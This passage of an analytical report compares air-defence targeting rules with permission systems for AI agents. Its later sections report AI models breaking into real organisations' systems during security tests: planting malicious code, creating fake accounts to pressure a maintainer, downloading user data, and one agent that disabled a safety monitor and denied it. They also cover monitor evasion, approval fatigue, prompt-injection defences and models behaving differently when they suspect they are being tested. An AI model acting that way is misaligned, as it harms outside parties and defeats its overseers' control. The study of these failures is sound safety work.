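Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the September text did not fully reflect the progress made but was good enough to start negotiations. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports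 that the 128 countries agreed instead to keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says the outcome was watered down because large arms producers, including the United States, opposed stronger measures, and that any future measures may or may not be binding. For now, no treaty specifically limits the types of target that autonomous weapons as a whole may attack.

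### The duty to verify

Existing law could limit the harm from a bad target profile. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that a target is not one. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

An officer who approves a class of target can verify beforehand that the class is lawful and that the profile suits the area, but cannot verify an object that has not yet appeared. The ICRC therefore holds that neither instructions issued in advance nor a technical feature such as automatic deactivation fulfils the duty by itself. The law may require a force to use a slower weapon that leaves time for a person to intervene, if that is feasible. There may be no slower weapon that works against a ballistic missile, so the duty leaves more room for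 automatic fire in that case than in an attack on parked vehicles.

Networks complicate the duty further. Sari describes systems in which one node detects a possible target, another validates it and a third attacks it, and the roles change with circumstances. Unless the force has assigned someone to check the result, each unit could reasonably assume that another has checked it. In April 2003, more than one Patriot battery reported the same false missile, so a second report may not be independent verification either.

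### The Tornado under the proposed limits

An anti-radiation missile is military by nature on any reading, so the proposed limit on target types would have permitted automatic attacks on that category, to which the Tornado shot down by a Patriot crew had been assigned. It would also have permitted attacks on ballistic missiles, the category that led to the loss of the F/A-18. Both categories were lawful targets, but friendly aircraft could still be misclassified as belonging to them. The ban on targeting people would not have helped, because the weapon was aimed at an object. The rule against attacking civilians would not have helped either, because the airmen were military personnel.

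Supporters of the limit can fairly answer that they proposed it alongside limits on place, duration and understanding. Those limits are meant to address the problems that remain even when the class of target is lawful.

The limit on where autonomous weapons may be used would keep them away from civilians. In the Persian Gulf in 1988, it would have ruled out automatic fire at aircraft near the airway that Iran Air Flight 655 was using. But it would also have required the manual setting that the captain of USS Stark preferred before the Iraqi attack on his ship. A rule about civilians would not have protected the Tornado. To protect it, planners would have had to consider friendly aircraft too, for instance by keeping return routes clear of the batteries.

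Limiting how long a battery stays in automatic mode can greatly reduce mistakes. Suppose ten friendly aircraft an hour fly through a battery's area and one in 1,000 of them fits the profile of a missile. A battery that stays in automatic mode 24 hours a day will engage a friendly aircraft about once every four days. If its crew uses automatic mode only for the 15 minutes after a launch warning, and gets one warning a day, the rate falls to about once in 400 days. But a missile that arrives without a warning may get through.

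The requirement to understand the weapon is the one most relevant to the Tornado case. According to the ICRC, users must know how the sensors work, what the profile includes and how the system might err in the place where they use it. If they activate it without knowing what else could trigger a strike, the attack is indiscriminate. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft, so a commander who took the requirement seriously could have learned of the problem. The commander could then have either changed the criteria or kept friendly aircraft from flying in a way that met them.

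It is hard to say how much understanding is enough. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that operators of older defensive systems are more likely to know what might trigger them, because the target profiles are fixed and fairly simple, covering projectiles in the sky. That is probably true compared with a weapon that uses machine learning to recognise vehicles. But the Patriot's "missile" category depended on a complicated set of flight criteria, and the crew had no easy way to tell that a jet descending to land could meet them. A better test of understanding would be to show crews recorded tracks of friendly aircraft and ask which ones the computer would label as missiles.

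## Writing permission rules for AI agents

Before either Patriot or Phalanx entered service, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, fail-safe defaults, covers the cases that designers overlook. It says that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it.

Their first reason was that the designers of a large system will always fail to think properly about some of the things in it, and it is safer if those things stay closed. The second was that users who cannot work because somebody forgot to permit a legitimate use will complain, whereas if somebody forgets to forbid a dangerous use, everything seems to work and the gap can go unnoticed for years.

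People who set up AI agents have the same choice between an allowlist, which permits only the actions it names, and a denylist, which permits everything except the actions it names. Suppose an agent could take 50 kinds of action, and the person writing its rules has judged 30 safe and 10 dangerous but hasn't considered the other 10. An allowlist of the safe actions would permit only those 30, while a denylist of the dangerous ones would permit 40, including the 10 that nobody considered.

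### Why a default-hostile rule resembles a denylist

A default-hostile rule sounds strict, and so does an allowlist, so it is tempting to treat them as equivalents. In fact they are close to opposites. The dangerous act in air defence is firing, and a crew that may fire at anything not shown to be friendly has permission to do the dangerous act unless an exception applies. That is how a denylist works. The weapons control statuses make the comparison clearer:

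| Status | Aircraft nobody has identified | Nearest rule for an AI agent | Action that no rule mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | Denylist | Goes ahead |
| Weapons tight | May not fire | Allowlist | Does not go ahead |
| Weapons hold | Only on a direct order | Approval prompt for every action | Goes ahead only if a person approves |

The comparison is inexact in places. For example, the 1988 message about tracks from Iran covered only how to label them, so it worked like a denylist only to the extent that crews treated the label as grounds to fire.

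Refusing can also be unsafe. A Patriot battery that is not allowed to fire can lose the troops it protects. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that the 1975 principle of denying access by default may no longer be enough for cars, aircraft and other physical systems. Software agents usually lose only time when a rule stops them. But if an agent has moved half of a customer database to a new server and is then blocked, the company may be worse off than if the agent had finished or never started. Rule writers can reduce this risk by checking the permissions for a whole task before the agent begins.

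### Tools, scopes, prompts and reviewers

An agent affects the outside world through tool calls, each made up of a tool's name and some details, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message. A developer can limit the agent by leaving tools out or by giving it narrow credentials. An agent whose database password allows only reading cannot delete a record, whatever it decides to do. Allowlists and denylists then determine which of the remaining calls are allowed, and an approval prompt refers doubtful ones to a person. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already had a word for such a step, "prescript", meaning a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgement before access.

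Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, combines most of these methods. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search run without a permission prompt, as do commands that match rules the user has written. Anthropic also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder because programmers can inspect and undo the edits. Everything else, including most operating system commands, used to require the user's approval by default.

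In auto mode, a second AI model reviews those remaining actions in place of the user. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards a block, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. Its instructions contain more than twenty block rules, including ones against deleting stored data in bulk and switching off logging, and a few exceptions. The reviewing model must also decide whether the user really authorised the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must stop and ask the user.

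The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and it removed the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. This makes the reviewer's judgment more independent than the matching report from a second Patriot battery in April 2003, but it also leaves the reviewer with less evidence. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

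Auto mode differs from both of Patriot's operating modes because another machine authorises the agent's actions. Nobody needs to be watching. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scheduled runs on Anthropic's servers normally start in auto mode, and the user does not choose the mode. Some actions still pause the run until a person opens the session and answers.

### A rule for deleting temporary files

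A tool name or command pattern stands in for an intended class of actions, much as a target profile does for an intended class of targets. Suppose a team wants to let its agent delete temporary files without asking. The team means files that nobody will need again, but a computer has no record of what people will need. So the team writes a rule the computer can check, which allows the agent to delete any file in the "/tmp" folder that nobody has changed for seven days.

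Nine days ago, Ana, an analyst, ran out of disk space and saved the only copy of her survey results in that folder. The agent deletes the results. Neither the agent nor the software has malfunctioned, and testing the software against the written rule would have found nothing wrong.

The team could lengthen the waiting period. Suppose people still need 20 of the folder's 1,000 files, and 15 of those 20 have changed in the past week. The seven-day rule would delete the other five. A 30-day rule might delete only one needed file, but it might also leave 600 useless files on a disk the agent was supposed to clear. No age limit can separate Ana's results from useless files of the same age, just as no pressure setting on a landmine can separate a soldier from a farmer of the same weight.

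A better rule would let the agent delete only files that it created during the same task. Ana's results would then be safe at any age, though other programs' leftover files would pile up. Alternatively, the team can let the agent move old files to a holding folder that empties after 30 days, instead of deleting them immediately. This gives Ana time to notice the mistake and recover her results, which an air defence crew cannot do after firing on the wrong aircraft.

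The team can also make an error in how it writes the condition. A poorly written checker might accept any command whose text fits the pattern `rm /tmp/*`, where "rm" means delete and the asterisk stands for any characters. The command `rm /tmp/../home/ana/thesis.docx` fits, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it deletes a file in Ana's home folder. A programmer can find and fix that fault, but the survey results would still be lost, because in that case the rule worked as written.

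OpenAI (2025), in an earlier version of its rules for model behaviour, gave the example of an assistant that misreads a request to clean up and deletes all the files. It advised working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking about those. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work in a software project) from a shared server. In an example adapted from the log, the user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

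### Progent and AgentSpec

Researchers have tested whether stricter rules stop attacks without making agents useless. Most of the attacks tested are prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material the agent will read.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system that checks an agent's every tool call against an allowlist written for the task. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in one of her emails. The task is to summarize her recent emails and send her the summary on Slack. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. By then, the agent may read the 20 latest emails and send Slack messages only to the user. No rule mentions sending email, so Progent blocks the call to forward the inbox, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

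A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent gathers more information. The model might also be fooled, so a separate program uses exact logic to check whether each revision widens or narrows what the agent may do. Narrower rules take effect immediately, and wider ones need approval. In one set of tests, only 6 percent of revisions needed approval.

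With agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent on ASB. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools regardless of the details of each call, stopped fewer attacks and interfered with more legitimate work.

The main figures come from tests in which Progent automatically approved every wider set of rules, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The approval requirement, the part of the design that comes with a proof, therefore blocked nothing in those tests, and the improvement came from the language model's skill at writing rules. When a person reviewed the rules and removed the inappropriate ones, no attack succeeded, but that result depends on the reviewer reading the rules before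 approving them.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees hold only if the rules are correct and complete. It adds that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's results may lead the system to loosen the rules. The approval step addresses this last problem only if somebody uses it well. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could have spotted them without knowing in advance which tools to trust. The Patriot crew whose display showed a Tornado as a missile had a similar difficulty.

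*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is closer to a denylist, because an action that triggers no rule goes ahead. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to make a bank transfer and the recipient is not a family member, it must ask the user first.

Researchers tested permission rules on a simulated household robot, using ten categories of dangerous task, such as starting fires and breaking things. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous tasks in a category, and with them it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent, so the rules prevented about one in every 13 safe tasks it would otherwise have finished.

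Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught more than 90 percent of a programming agent's unsafe programs. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333, or 79 percent. The share rises to 91 percent without two categories in which the programs did not contain the fault that the researchers had asked for. When the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, they let 58 run because these could do no harm, so about one alarm in six was false.

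The researchers had written these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show that a denylist can stop dangers somebody has listed. Saltzer and Schroeder were worried about the dangers nobody lists. Another experiment came closer to testing that concern by having OpenAI's o1 model write rules after seeing a tenth of the cases. For the programming agent, the model's rules caught 87 percent of the rest. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files that had appeared in the examples. When told to prevent harm from poured liquids, the model wrote a rule that was far too broad, banning pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a houseplant.

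### How often people approve, and what the reviewing model misses

Many systems leave the hard cases to the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accepted 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts by August 2026, up from 93 percent in an earlier Anthropic account. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

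A high approval rate is by itself weak evidence that users review prompts carelessly, because if 5 prompts in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they can push back, but they may reject a plan because of taste rather than safety.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

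A second check adds little if it seldom catches what the first one misses. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 and still let 110 through.

The experiment probably put the human reviewers at a disadvantage, however. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad command could not harm anything they cared about. They also lacked a real user's main advantage over any automated reviewer, which is knowing what he meant. Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for a model to recognise, and auto mode's known weakness is not in catching them.

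That weakness shows in Anthropic's earlier tests. The reviewing model blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who approves each action carefully.

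Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, later tested the reviewing model by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the model, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Much of the gain came from better evidence, such as whether a code repository was public or private. In a separate test of prompt injection by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But attempts succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even without a reviewer, so the result is mostly due to the models, not the permission system.

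Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged by its safety systems. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The comparison is suggestive at best, because users chose their own mode, and those doing risky work may have preferred to approve each step themselves.

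Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable result. In a test on 128 ambiguous situations in running computer systems, auto mode failed to stop 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked. The report is second-hand, and the testers deliberately chose ambiguous situations, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. According to the report, many of the risky changes were file edits, which the reviewing model never saw because Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder. This rule uses a file's location as a proxy for whether an edit is easy to undo. Edits inside the folder usually are easy to undo, but not if the file holds the settings of a live server and another program applies the change at once.

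### Standing approvals and borrowed credentials

An agent's permissions can widen in the same ways as a weapon's targets, through extension, new surroundings or habit. Habit is the easiest to measure. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to let some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allowed every command. Another 43 percent had rules with much the same effect, such as permission to run any Python program, which can delete files, send data or start other programs.

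Few of these users probably meant to give the agent unlimited power. More likely, the agent kept asking to run a harmless Python script until the user picked the option that stopped the questions. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the checks. Auto mode ignores the very broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a system should check every access. They were sceptical of schemes that save effort by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A "Don't ask again" option is such a scheme, since it applies a user's earlier approval to later requests.

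Credentials widen an agent's scope less visibly. If an agent may use any credential it can find, its scope includes every account those credentials open, even though nobody wrote that scope down. In one case adapted from Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. It found one that might have worked, but someone had issued that token for a different purpose. In another case, an agent needed read-only access to billing records but tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it.

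The surroundings can also change while a rule stays the same. A team may let its agent upload code to a shared repository, then make that repository public six months later. The same command now publishes the company's code. This is why Anthropic's reviewing model checks where the code is going. The software can change too. The first version of the handbook described a check that rejected certain uploads to a colleague's branch, but the documentation used for the later version doesn't mention it. A team that had relied on this check would have to find out whether it still existed.

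Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a list of who can open a file now doesn't show everyone who could gain access, because a person who isn't on the list may be able to change it, or change who can change it. An agent that can edit its own permission settings has, in effect, every permission those settings control, so Anthropic's default block rules cover such edits.

The simplest remedy is to let permissions end with the task, as Progent does by writing new rules for each request. This brings back the prompts that led people to grant standing approvals. A team could instead keep the standing rules, list them every month with the number of times each has been used, and delete any that nobody can explain.

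### Where the instructions are silent

All these methods assume that somebody can write the right rules. OpenAI relies more on the model's judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduced a new version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company wants models that can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

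The temporary files example shows why judgement is useful. Nobody would write a rule about survey results in the wrong folder, but a sensible assistant that saw a file named "survey_final_only_copy" would ask before deleting it. It would also know to water the houseplant and not the laptop, without needing a list of things that may get wet.

OpenAI's Model Spec still includes rules. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it keeps a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), most of the other rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

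OpenAI also sees a danger in too much judgement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, while one that privately decides what a person "really" wants takes the decision away from them. OpenAI says the model should instead point out what the person may have overlooked and then let them decide. Models should also not get round a prohibition by handing the forbidden action to another agent.

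The main objection is that judgement is harder to check. A program can instantly verify that a Slack message is going only to the permitted person, and one can prove that Progent lets no wider permission take effect without approval, but nobody can prove that a model will act with care. Testers can only count its failures across many situations, and the failure rate may differ in situations unlike the tests. Mowshowitz, who thinks the document is solid overall, complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. For the same reason, those examples don't help an evaluator decide whether a model's judgement was correct.

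OpenAI acknowledges that its models also fall short of the document. A week before the update, as Constantin notes, OpenAI disclosed that an agent of its own had removed a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. If an agent's judgement can fail in that way, its own account is poor evidence about the rest of its conduct.

Rules are easier to check only in the sense that an inspector can confirm that software follows them. The software may correctly follow a rule that doesn't match what its writers wanted, as happened with Patriot's missile criteria. Finding such errors requires imagining unusual cases, which a capable model may be quite good at.

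It therefore seems best to let the model's judgement restrict its actions but not extend them. Fixed rules would set the most an agent may do, and the model could decline or ask about anything within those limits that looked wrong. Poor judgement would then prevent some useful work, but it could not give the agent a new tool or a stranger's password. However, the agent must stop whenever a legitimate task needs something the rules left out. A person then has to approve the exception, and evidence from Claude Code suggests that this person may no longer be reading the approval prompts after the first 50.

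## AI agents that attacked systems outside their permitted scope

In 2026, models from several AI developers got into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests, when the fixed limits around the models failed. The organisations had nothing to do with the tests.

Anthropic examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a mock system and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet accessible. The instructions did not list the systems the models were allowed to attack.

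| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it described the outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package on a public software repository, then got into a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down | A replica of the internet, containing other competitors' targets |
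| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, and deleted a user's account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Got into a third party's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

By July, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and had found the first three cases, which involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Like the figure for Patriot mistakes per sortie, this rate includes many occasions when nothing prompted the system to attack.

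The rate was far higher in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The models had not been told to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

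Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### How "assumed simulated" resembled "assumed hostile"

The exercises allowed the models to attack only systems that were part of them. The models needed a default rule for systems that nobody had mentioned, and Mythos 5 and the research model assumed that everything around them was simulated. They therefore treated a stranger's system as a permitted target, much as the label "unknown assumed enemy" helped lead the crew of USS Vincennes to treat an airliner as one, although the crew's permission to attack was also limited.

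Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 made the slightly different assumption that anything they could reach from the exercise network was part of the exercise, but the effect was the same.

"Assumed hostile" applies to one track at a time, whereas "assumed simulated" applies to every system at once. An IFF reply from a track can refute the first assumption. The second is harder to refute because a model can reinterpret any evidence that the systems are real as evidence of a good simulation. When outside security scanners installed Mythos 5's package, the model treated them as scripted actors. The American standing order in the Gulf encouraged similar reasoning by warning that a suicide attacker would probably behave in a "normal" way.

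The assumption of a simulation was reasonable at first, because Anthropic had told the models it was true. A model might begin with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, then see three independent signs that are each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The first sign reduces the odds to about 10 to 1, and the second makes them about even. After the third, the real internet is about ten times as likely as a simulation. The signs may not be independent, because a thorough simulation would fake all of them, just as one dead power supply can make a transponder miss two interrogations. But the more a simulation has to fake, the less likely it is that anyone built it for one exercise.

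Mythos 5 could recognise signs that a system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly drew that conclusion from only 1 percent. It described 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest came from a real system.

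The assumption may have come from training. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use mock websites, where "this is simulated" is the right conclusion. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that conclusion to justify reckless or dishonest acts, such as guessing passwords. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to conclude this whenever they are uncertain, though it found no definite root cause. If so, the models applied a habit from mock environments to real ones, much as the Army took Patriot's automatic logic from a system built for the edge of space.

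The assumption also misled a model that Anthropic uses to check records of finished runs for dangerous behaviour. In a test on the Mythos 5 record, this monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Doing so would not be safe in every case, because the monitor caught the research model mainly through what that model had written about the harm.

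### Recognition and restraint

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September the company thought it had relied too much on what the model said it believed. Better identification can help if a model attacks because it has mistaken a stranger's system for a permitted one, but not if it knows the target is forbidden and attacks anyway.

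Rule writers can learn little about failures of restraint from air defence. The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado did not want to hit a friendly aircraft and would have held fire if they had recognised it as one. IFF is useful only because crews already want to spare their own side.

Opus 4.7 still fits that pattern, though it identified the target correctly and failed to check whether anyone had authorised the attack. In replays, it said that the company was real 89 percent of the time and that it had authority to access the company's system 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic showed the model a registration record for a long-established business, it still acted against the company in about 67 percent of replays, compared with 69 percent without the record. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23 percent, nearly all of which involved reading rather than tampering, and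 an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

AISI's replay experiment is harder to explain as a failure of recognition. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that altered this summary. The researchers took the record to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying every response so that it could not harm anyone. Separately, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

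With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they had answered that doing so would cause real harm, while the seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

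Anthropic's replays of its own Mythos 5 incident seem to conflict with this. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the next system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Weaker clues had little effect on whether it continued. At one decision point, they raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without them.

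The position of the information may explain some of the conflict. Anthropic put its line immediately before the decision, while AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when the model had read it three turns earlier. This cannot settle the matter because the two teams replayed different incidents with different wording.

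A correct answer to a direct question also doesn't show that the model's reasoning included that fact during the attack. In the AISI replays, between 43 and 89 percent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained no reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some of these models may have had the relevant fact available without using it, like the officer on the Vincennes who had the correct altitude on his console and never looked at it. A useful remedy for such cases would be to make the agent answer a question about permission just before each action that reaches a new outside system.

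That remedy would not be enough for a model that considers the prohibition and attacks anyway. When AISI's researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples. This is the clearest evidence of a failure to refrain, but the sample is small (a 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 31 percent), and the edited summary contained contradictory statements that the model had to reconcile. The 16 edits about who the maintainer was had stopped none of the attacks on their own, and adding the plain prohibition stopped most of them.

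An AI agent's restraint has to come from its training or from a block outside the model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle and was rewarded only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic released the other version, partly because its employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. The US Army made a similar choice when it trained Patriot crews to engage early and spent little of the training on false alarms.

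### Lower rates in newer models

Both organisations also built new simulated scenarios in which a model could make progress by exceeding its limits. Järviniemi and colleagues counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 100 scenarios. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, a wider category that includes faking an identity or deceiving a person.

| Model | Attempted delivery (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
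|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. Anthropic's figures are probably higher partly because its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. In the AISI test, by contrast, OpenAI's more capable models had higher rates than its less capable ones.

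An attack rate of zero can also have different causes. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did not attack, their reasoning was mainly about harm or the limits of the task. The reasoning of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was mostly about practical obstacles, so these models might attack more often where the obstacles were smaller.

The low rates are harder to interpret because models may suspect they are being tested. In the AISI runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being evaluated only 2 percent of the time, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Suppose a model attacks in 20 percent of runs when it suspects nothing and never attacks when it suspects its conduct is being tested. If it becomes suspicious in 95 percent of runs, its measured rate falls from 20 percent to 1 percent, but it is just as dangerous outside the laboratory when it suspects nothing. Järviniemi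 and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the decline to better alignment.

The measured rate can be too high if a model correctly concludes that nothing around it is real and attacks because nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate is hard to apply to the real internet. In Anthropic's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. AISI still recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, because Mythos 5 made the same statement when it was wrong.

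Some of the improvement is probably genuine. Anthropic also gave newer models the record of the real Mythos 5 incident, up to where Mythos 5 had committed to the attack. Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed about 85 percent of the time, compared with only about 23 percent for Mythos 5. These records came from the real internet, so they should look less staged, but each model took only one more turn and was continuing work it hadn't started. The result also varied by incident, and Opus 5 almost never declined when given the research model's record.

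### Where agents differ from weapons

Patriot does harm by firing, so the people who write its rules mainly have to describe what it may fire at. Rules for agents are harder to write, because an agent can do harm through many different acts, and several that look harmless may add up to an attack. While trying to publish its package, Mythos 5 looked for email accounts, phone numbers and money. When an investigator asked in a replay why it was going ahead, it replied that registering a throwaway account wasn't the harmful act itself. A rule against only the last step would stop this agent late, and a rule against each earlier step would also block a good deal of ordinary work. Developers can, however, disconnect an agent from everything outside its task, whereas an air force can't remove everything but its targets from the sky. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened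 if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

Permissible targets should be easier to specify for AI agents because they have more time. The Patriot crew had about a minute, while Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a rule could require the agent to stop and ask about any system it cannot identify. Waiting is also much less risky for a model, which can only fail the exercise, than for a captain, who may lose his ship by holding fire. If harming a stranger's system is 100 times as bad as failing the exercise, the model should go ahead only when the chance that the system is real is below about 1 percent. In one replay, Mythos 5 put that chance at 5 percent, about five times the threshold. When the investigator asked why it was proceeding, it revised the figure to "1 to 2%" or less and continued.

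Extra time helps only if the agent has someone to ask or a way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to quit, but another configuration error kept the command from working. It looked for other ways to reach its target, then explored and found the third party's machine. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to give up, the model used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When Anthropic offered the same exit later, while the model was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. An early instruction can also lose its effect over a long run, as the scope reminders did after three turns.

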